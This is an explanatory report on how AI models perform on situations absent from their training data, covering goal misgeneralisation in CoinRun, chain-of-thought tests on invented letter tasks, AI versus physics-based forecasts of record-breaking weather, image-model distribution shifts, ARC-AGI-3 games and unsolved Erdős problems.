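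The developers rewarded the right goal. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the training data could not determine which of the two the agent would learn. This is another example of underspecification, in this case of the agent's goal.

To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should have stopped there. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

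The researchers call such a failure goal misgeneralisation. They define it by comparing how probable the agent's moves would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable they would be if it were following an arbitrary list of moves. If the first probability is higher but the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. In a simple grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of pursuing a goal by this measure. The figure was 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation is only practical in very small worlds.

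An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Nearly all of the standard agent's success came from running into the coin by accident, although its score alone might suggest that it was pursuing the coin with moderate success.

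When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably, and more random levels helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, including the first four fifths, where no coin had appeared during training. It needed only enough variation to make "go right" a worse strategy than "get the coin", not examples of every position.

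An agent in a maze game needed more variety in its training. The cheese it had to find was at first always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear within a small region around that corner, the agent still relied on the location, and it stopped only once the region was quite large. In a different version of the maze, the researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

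These agents were small networks, each trained on a single game, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiments show that a gap in otherwise correct data can change which goal an agent pursues without reducing its skill.

### Step-by-step reasoning in language models

It is much harder to withhold a situation from a large language model, because nobody can be sure what its training text contains. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing a task and training models only on that task. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

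The task uses strings of letters and two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the second moves the first letter to the end. For example, APPL becomes NCCY after the first operation and CCYN after the second. The models learned to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

With two operations there are four possible pairs. On pairs that were in the training data, the models got every step right. The researchers then withheld some pairs:

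| Pairs in the training data | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three other pairs | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| The three other pairs | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace, move | Move, replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move, replace | Replace, move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models had practised each operation as both a first and a second step, but they almost never got the new combination right. In the last two rows, the models instead gave a correct answer after an incorrect step. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that applies them in the order it was trained on still gets the right answer. When the researchers replaced one operation with reversing the string, so that order mattered, these correct answers disappeared.

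Changes in length and format caused failures too. Models trained only on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question reduced accuracy, especially when the symbol was within the string or the names of the operations.

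Some of these tests are unfair as measures of reasoning. The most extreme ones asked about an operation that had never appeared in training, using a name such as "F2". Nobody could work out from the training data what F2 stands for, so a score of zero was inevitable. In the same way, no forecaster could tell apart the two countries with identical electricity records. The tests with new pairs of familiar operations are informative because their answers follow from what the models had practised.

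Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error:

average loss in use ≤ average loss in training + 2B × D + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the probability that the limit holds. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of cases. For a task that never occurs in training, D is 1 and the formula gives a limit above 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the theorem doesn't rule out any result on new tasks, from perfect performance to complete failure, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

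### Does the result apply to larger models?

These models were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so the results may not apply to one. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing a range of sizes. The models they trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mainly weights), and size made little difference. They also further trained two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter task and found similar trends.

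These models differ from a chatbot in the variety of their training data as well as in size. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on two operations has no more variety in its data than a small one. In CoinRun, variety in the levels changed what the agent learned. A chatbot trains on thousands of kinds of problem in which people combine familiar steps in new ways, and this could teach it to combine steps in general. The further training of the two larger models does not settle whether it does, because the letter task was artificial and just as narrow for them.

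The researchers' results suggest that variety in the training data matters. When they added some of the withheld pairs to the training data, about 15 examples in every 100,000 were enough for a model to learn the new pair quickly. They also cite earlier work in which models generalised strongly in arithmetic, but only after the designers built the structure of the task into the way the model numbers positions. A model's failure on longer problems can therefore depend on its design as well as its data.

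The word "mirage" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports. The experiments show that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having learned a procedure that carries over to the next problem, but not that chatbots reason this way in general. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings lack the richness of language, and that they could not measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's training data.

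### From withheld situations to real gaps

Withholding a situation from training only approximates one that has never happened. FourCastNet had to forecast Category 5 cyclones after training on none stronger than Category 2. The weather models in use have trained on Category 5 cyclones, so only a cyclone stronger than any on record would be outside their training range. Such a cyclone might be closer to their training data and easier to forecast. Sun and colleagues used a single cut-off, so their results do not show how quickly forecasts get worse as a cyclone gets further from the training data. Repeating the experiment with only Category 5 removed, and then with Categories 4 and 5 removed, would help answer this.

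Such a series is unlikely for the largest models because it would take so much computing. Training one version of FourCastNet took about seven days on four graphics processors, so training all 25 would take almost six months on the same processors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) nevertheless recommends removing extreme events and retraining to find out how much newer models rely on similar events in their data. Sun and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs less computing. Researchers could train a model on a short stretch of weather simulated by a physical climate model, use the trained model to generate a much longer record, and compare its extremes with those in hundreds of years of the original simulation.

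Researchers must also decide what counts as the same situation. If Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones only from the North Atlantic, they would have concluded that FourCastNet forecasts unfamiliar storms fairly well, even though strong cyclones from other oceans would have remained in the data. For a chatbot, close relatives of a withheld problem could be anywhere in the training text, reworded or translated. The cleanest experiments are therefore possible only with models whose data researchers can fully control, and these are the least like the chatbots people use.

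These experiments also do not measure how often failures happen in practice, because the researchers choose how many unfamiliar cases to include. For example, all 20 cyclones in the main test reached Category 5.

Researchers can also withhold only situations that have already occurred. Before 2020, nobody could have tested the supermarket forecasts by removing pandemic years from the sales records, because the records contained none.

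## Tests of AI forecasts on record-breaking weather

Weather keeps producing conditions that no past data contain, so researchers can also test finished models without withholding any data from their training. They check a model's forecasts for record-breaking days after its training data end.

Tests on record-breaking weather usually compare an AI forecast with a physics-based one. Both start from an estimate of the current state of the global atmosphere. A physics-based program calculates the next state from equations for the movement of air and heat, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. The same equations apply above and below a record temperature, although the program has to approximate anything smaller than its grid cells, such as a single thundercloud. A learned model such as FourCastNet instead predicts the next state from patterns in several decades of past weather.

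Small errors in the starting estimate grow, so forecasters often calculate many forecasts for the same day from slightly different starting points. They call the set an ensemble and each forecast a member. If 10 of 50 members predict more than 38°C, the forecast chance of that is 20 per cent. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces a 50-member ensemble and HRES, a single high-resolution forecast that many researchers consider the best of the physics-based ones.

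### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they looked up the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these as a record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

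The number of separate events is much smaller than the number of records counted, because a heatwave that breaks the record in 100 cells for three days, with two checks a day, counts 600 times. Even with this repeated counting, heat records make up only about one in 1,100 of the year's cases, so they have little effect on a model's average score.

Over all of 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). For temperature, all except Pangu-Weather did better than HRES at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. In forecasts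 two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, goes further in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). He claims that the laws of physics keep forecasts such as HRES reliable even in atmospheric states nobody has observed. If this explanation is right, the AI models have the same weakness as the models in the electricity example. Other researchers have since explained the same results differently.

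### Averages and single runs

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the two kinds of forecast have different targets. Developers typically train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible outcome.

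Suppose a day has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 30°C and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The average is 32°C. A model that always forecasts 32°C for such days has the smallest possible average squared error but never predicts a record. A single run of a physics-based model might forecast 40°C in 20 per cent of such cases, but no more often on the days that reach 40°C than on the days that don't.

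| | Forecast of the average | Single run |
|---|---|---|
| How often it predicts a record | Never | 20% of days |
| Typical error, all days | 4.0°C | 5.7°C |
| Average error on record days | 8°C too low | 8°C too low |
| Typical error on record days | 8.0°C | 8.9°C |

Averaging can therefore explain why the AI models predicted too few records and why their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. For example, a forecast of 32°C is 8 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 40°C and 10 degrees too low if it reaches 42°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an ideal forecast of the average would follow this pattern.

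But averaging does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, the single run is just as far below the true temperature on average, and its typical error is larger. To do better on record days, a single run must contain extra information about the coming weather, predict extremes too often, or be compared against a more favourable standard. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80 per cent of heat records, and attribute this to HRES being a single run. If the possible temperatures were spread evenly around the ensemble average, a run without extra information or a warm bias would be above it only about half the time.

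A lack of examples in the training data is unlikely to be the only reason GraphCast underestimated the records. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that its developers had trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the record-breaking days of 2020 used in the test. This version still had larger errors than HRES on those records, and its errors still grew with the margin.

### The forecaster's dilemma

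The main results of Zhang and colleagues cover only days on which a record occurred, which creates a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If nobody checks the other days, a forecaster can score well by always predicting extremes. For example, if only days of record heat count, someone who tends to forecast too low can improve their score by adding 5 degrees to every forecast, because false alarms on other days are ignored.

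Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add two checks. In the first, they measured what share of the predicted records occurred and what share of the actual records each model had predicted, so false alarms counted. They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down to offset any general tendency to forecast too low. HRES still did better than the AI models. In the second check, they used only cases where both HRES and the further-trained GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES again had smaller errors.

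Wessel and colleagues set their thresholds in advance and score every forecast, whether or not a record followed. One of their main measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record fell and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a record falls on one day in 100. A forecaster who is certain of a record every day scores 0 on that day but 1 on the other 99, an average of 0.99. A forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance every day averages 0.0099.

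### Ensembles against ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. Developers train such AI systems to produce a range of possible outcomes instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same past weather. But in forecasts of heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score, for which lower is better, was 24 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent lower.

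They also found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the midday temperature was higher than every physics-based member predicted, even in the forecast from 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the real one. Engelke's claim about the reliability of physics-based forecasts is therefore too strong.

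These percentages again cover only days with records, so an ensemble can improve them by making its forecasts more spread out or hotter. Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. The share of records hotter than every member's forecast fell to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as for the AI ensembles. Most of the physics-based ensemble's missed records therefore came from a flaw that forecasters can correct without changing the physics. However, its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent, and it now gave records too high a probability. The Brier scores are better evidence that the AI ensembles were ahead, because they also take false alarms into account.

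### Different records of the same weather

The ranking also depends on whether researchers treat ERA5 or the starting estimates for HRES as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES estimates, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The HRES estimates have a finer grid, so they include more detail in mountains and along coasts.

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the common convention of checking the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting estimates. This may have helped HRES, because its estimates were slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the temperature records found in ERA5. HRES still did better when the researchers checked it and the operational AI models against the same HRES estimates. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the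 reference data could reverse the ranking.

The newer results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES estimates as the reference, and Google had also used these to train the AI ensembles. When compared with ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records at these stations was 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19 per cent better at three and a half. But 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were above every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles' lead was much smaller than in the comparison with the HRES estimates. Some of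 the misses are to be expected, because a station measures the temperature at one point, while a forecast gives a single value for a whole grid cell.

### Records against the wrong years

Pangu-Weather and FuXi trained on no data from after 2017, so a value that broke the 1979 to 2017 record for a given place and month was outside their training range. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included values as extreme as some of these records.

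The gap between the years used to define records and the years used for training is larger in the newer study. Wessel and colleagues also define records against 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Suppose a town's July record was 36°C in 2017, and July temperatures there then reached 39°C in 2019 and 38°C in 2022. The 2022 day would count as a record, although the model had trained on a hotter July day there. The test by Wessel and colleagues therefore cannot show on its own that WeatherNext 2 predicts temperatures beyond its training range.

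Van Velthoven and colleagues removed this problem by defining records against 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022. They also measured how far each value exceeded the old record:

depth = (new value − old record) / s

Depth is the amount by which a day's temperature exceeds the old record, divided by s, the standard deviation of the highest values for that month across the 43 years. If the old record is 38°C and s is 2 degrees, a day at 41°C has a depth of 1.5. For each depth, the researchers used all days to score the predicted chance of passing that level and the predicted severity.

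Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one for heat and cold records at almost every lead time and depth. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank for deeper records and longer lead times. Some of the gains came mainly from days without a record, when the AI ensembles gave a lower probability of one. That is useful in a warning system, but it is different from predicting the records that do occur.

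This is the best evidence so far that AI forecasts can remain useful when weather breaks local records. But it covers only one year, and its grid cells are about 170 kilometres across at the equator, which smooths out local peaks.

### Information in a forecast that is too low

A single AI forecast may contain more warning of a record than its value suggests. If temperatures near 40°C have followed one in five forecasts of 32°C, a forecaster who knows this can warn of a heatwave. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured this information with a score they call the weighted potential CRPS. (CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.)

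The researchers first turned each model's forecasts into probabilities by looking at what weather had followed similar forecasts. They assumed only that a higher forecast could not make high values less likely. They then added up the Brier scores for all thresholds beyond the record. GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time in 2020, with monthly records defined against 1979 to 2019.

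The score measures only potential skill because the conversion uses outcomes from the test year, which no forecaster has in advance. If the method used only past outcomes, it would put the chance of breaking the record at zero for every model, because it gives probability only to values that have already occurred. The result shows that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about records, but a forecaster would need another method to use it.

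*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the first author of the original test, compared the scoring methods on the same forecasts. It tested three AI models on 2022, a year none of them had trained on, and used the same starting estimates and reference data for HRES and the AI models. HRES tended to do best when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that covered every day. The AI models' errors came mostly from missed records, and HRES's mostly from false alarms.

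The weight given to each kind of error is partly a choice. One of the scores is a squared error that covers only values beyond the record. If a forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature is one degree above it, the penalty is 1. The penalty for the reverse, a false alarm, is 3. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer a score that penalises missed records more than false alarms.

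Biegert and colleagues report in their paper on the potential score that HRES also did best on this score at short lead times in the 2022 test, but not consistently at longer ones. This suggests that HRES contains somewhat more information about records in the next few days than AI models that produce a single forecast do. It would also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times.

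### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, so record temperatures are easier to forecast than the winds near the centre of a cyclone. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on strong tropical cyclones, whether or not they broke a record. They include 41 from 2025 with enough usable forecasts. For about 90 per cent of those 41, WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) forecast the cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble. It also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

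WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, still forecast peak winds that were too weak. The physics-based ensemble's average peak wind was closer to the reference.

The training data may be part of the reason. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the AI models' cyclones were close in strength to those in ERA5, even though the models had trained further on the HRES estimates. The researchers point out that this resemblance does not prove the cause. If the models did learn to underestimate these winds from ERA5, adding more ERA5 cyclones to the training data would not correct the problem, because the error is systematic. The models did reproduce the relationship between strong wind and low pressure. The correlation between the two was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 in the HRES estimates.

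### When a record is not a new kind of event

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. They conclude that AI models are competitive with physics-based models on extremes as severe as those in the training data, but that physics-based models are still better on record-breaking events. But only a handful of the studies cover such events, and almost all of those test single forecasts from models trained to minimize squared error. The review also excludes preprints, so it does not cover the newer tests of AI ensembles.

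Results for single events are mixed. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the High Plains of the United States by more than 34°C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature drop. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts typically move. If so, relying on past patterns improved their timing but may also have kept them from predicting the extreme drop.

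The rainfall in Dubai in 2024 was about twice the highest amount in the training data for the region. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, still forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who examined these forecasts attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and call this transfer between regions "translocation". The models in the cyclone-removal experiment similarly transferred what they had learned from one ocean to another.

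Weather that breaks a local record can therefore be common in other places or seasons. If a town's January record is 14°C, a January day at 15°C breaks it, even if every April brings warmer days. Wessel and colleagues also compare each hour with earlier values for the same hour, so a warm night can set a record even if it is cooler than an ordinary afternoon. A global model trains on all months and on warmer places, so it may have learned from them how such temperatures arise.

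The newer tests are good evidence against the claim that AI forecasts in general stop working at the local record, at least for temperature. They provide much less evidence about weather unlike anything in the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have limits there, and consider it an open question whether the models can forecast unprecedented tropical cyclones or extreme rain. None of these tests separates records that resemble past events elsewhere from records that do not. Researchers could sort the records by how closely they match any event in the training data, from any place or season, and check whether AI models do worse on the least similar ones.

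## Tests of trained models on newly collected data and new problems

Weather models can be tested on new weather every day, but for photographs, games and mathematics, someone has to collect or invent the new cases. What a test shows depends on how much those cases differ from the training data.

### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing image models on the same ImageNet test photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test.

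Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the models hardly changed on the new photographs, and that each point gained on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. For example, if one model fell from 70 to 56 per cent and a better one from 80 to 69, a lead of 10 points on the old test would become 13 on the new. This counted against the suspicion that developers had gradually tuned their models to the old photographs, because later gains on the old test would then have carried over less and less. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that even this small difference lowered the models' accuracy.

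The new photographs showed the same categories of object as the old ones, so they differed from past data much less than the first 35°C day did in the electricity example. Accuracy can drop even when people try to keep the distribution the same. But most answers were still correct, and a developer would have chosen about the same model using either the old test or the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data for many models and tests, with exceptions that include a set of tumour images.

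### Tumour images from another hospital

The tumour images belong to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on shifts that occur in practice. Each image is a patch of lymph node tissue, 96 pixels square, and the model has to decide whether the centre contains any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

*Accuracy on the Line* describes a version of a tumour-detection test in which models train on 302,436 patches of tissue images from three hospitals. The models are then tested on 33,560 other patches from those hospitals and 85,054 from a hospital absent from the training data. Models trained in the standard way classified about 93 per cent of patches correctly at the familiar hospitals and about 70 per cent at the new one, so their error rate roughly quadrupled. Earlier work suggests that images differ between hospitals mainly because laboratories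 stain the tissue differently. This is covariate shift, because the stain changes the colours in the image without changing whether the tissue contains a tumour.

The 23-point gap is a rough measure of the effect of changing hospitals. The ordinary test uses patches from the same 30 slides as the training data, so the models had already trained on neighbouring tissue. Patches from new patients at the hospitals used in training would make a fairer comparison. All 85,054 patches in the harder test come from only 10 slides at one hospital, and another hospital could be much easier or much harder.

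### Does broader training data remove the problem?

If models fail because they learned from too few hospitals or kinds of photograph, training them on far more varied data may help. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and captions collected across the web. It did better than any earlier model on several tests that researchers had designed to be out-of-distribution for ImageNet models, such as sketches of familiar objects.

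CLIP may do well on unusual images such as sketches because its varied training data taught it features that carry over to new kinds of image, or because the web contains so many sketches that they were not new to it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still did far better on the unusual images than ImageNet models with the same score on ordinary photographs, so close matches in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

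The remaining data could still include sketches that did not closely match any test image, just as removing strong cyclones from one ocean left those in the others. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) went further and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. It found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on sketches and other artwork depended on having such images in the training data. Broad data therefore helps partly because fewer kinds of image are new to the model, and it helps less with kinds that the web lacks, such as scans from a new medical device.

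### Games that nobody had played before

Little is new to a model trained on the web, so some researchers invent their own test material. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games made by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also checked that the games differed enough from each other. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions were 400 lines each, the single program would have to be 400 lines or fewer.

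Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. A model's score for each level it completes depends on how many moves it makes:

level score = (human moves / model moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25 per cent for that level. A model that needs fewer moves than the baseline gets a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

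When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A model could get that score by matching the human baseline on the introductory level of about one game in 13 and completing nothing else. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The low score in March therefore did not reflect a lasting inability of AI models to learn unfamiliar games.

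That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and manages its memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. A second harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. With this harness, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In one of these runs, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

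OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The game was just as unfamiliar under these settings, so the earlier failure must have had more to do with memory than with novelty. A low score on new problems does not by itself show that the model failed because they were new.

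Other harnesses contain strategies written by people, which don't always work on other games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

Astra may also have trained on similar games. The foundation had made 25 of the games public, and a developer could generate many more like them. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of similar training for the two earlier tests in the series, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The test's data files use these colour codes, but the prompt had not mentioned them, so the model had probably trained on such files. ARC Prize deliberately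 made the private games in the new test different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful. It does not report which games OpenAI used to train Astra. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Problems solved after the training data ended

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had published when its training data ended. The First Proof project therefore uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all 10 first-round problems. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had expert referees grade the proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper on a separate test, Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one system received a passing grade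 on 7 of the second round's 10 problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom instead use problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open, and Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

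Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but the result did not count because it cost $405.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. When another OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in a plane, its ordinary written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a known result that the written version could cite.

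By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a collection of more than 700 papers that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all based on work by an unreleased model. This was a different model with different limits, so the increase from 2 to 17 does not measure how much any one system improved. It does show that the first result was a poor predictor of what AI could solve two months later.

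### How new is an unsolved problem?

The training data cannot contain a full solution to an open problem, but they may contain most of the ideas needed for one. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss this difficulty, which the mathematician Terence Tao also raised in a 2026 lecture. A model's output can range from reproducing a solution in its training data to combining known results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been studied in many papers. Even experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea.

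Success on such problems is still evidence against the claim that models can only repeat their training data. A new problem can be a combination of familiar parts, as with adding long numbers, and these models have found combinations that mathematicians missed. The results do not show what the models would do if their training data also lacked the necessary parts.

Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data, so they depend on the developer's stated cutoff date. According to Epoch AI, the latest published cutoff of any model it has tested on the Erdős problems is June 2026, before the first of the solutions. Later models may train on the published proofs, so Epoch suggests comparing those models only on the problems that were still open at their cutoff dates.

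Unpublished work can also cause disputes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that a mathematician collaborating with someone at Anthropic said OpenAI's model might have used his unpublished results. OpenAI denies this.

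When a developer can see only part of a test, its model's results on that part can be compared with its results on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems in an earlier version of the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. The model solved 25 per cent of the hidden problems and 11 per cent of the others. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model would probably have done better on those, but eight solutions are too few to rule out a small advantage.

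### Solving some problems and solving them reliably

A single solution to an open problem proves that a model can solve at least one. How often it succeeds is a separate question, and one that announcements rarely answer. In the words of Tao's lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Four sets of attempts do have a known total:

| Test | Attempted | Solved | How the proofs were checked |
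|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round, four AI systems | 10 problems | 7, each by at least one system | Expert referees |
| An earlier search for Lean proofs of Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra | 68 problems | 2 | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems | 372 claimed | Lean for 127 |

The success rates range from under 3 per cent to 70 per cent, mostly because the problems differ in difficulty. The people who posed the First Proof problems had already found a short proof for each, whereas mathematicians had been unable to solve many of the 68 Erdős problems for decades. In the first row, a problem also counts as solved if any of four systems solved it, so a person who used only one of them might have solved fewer.

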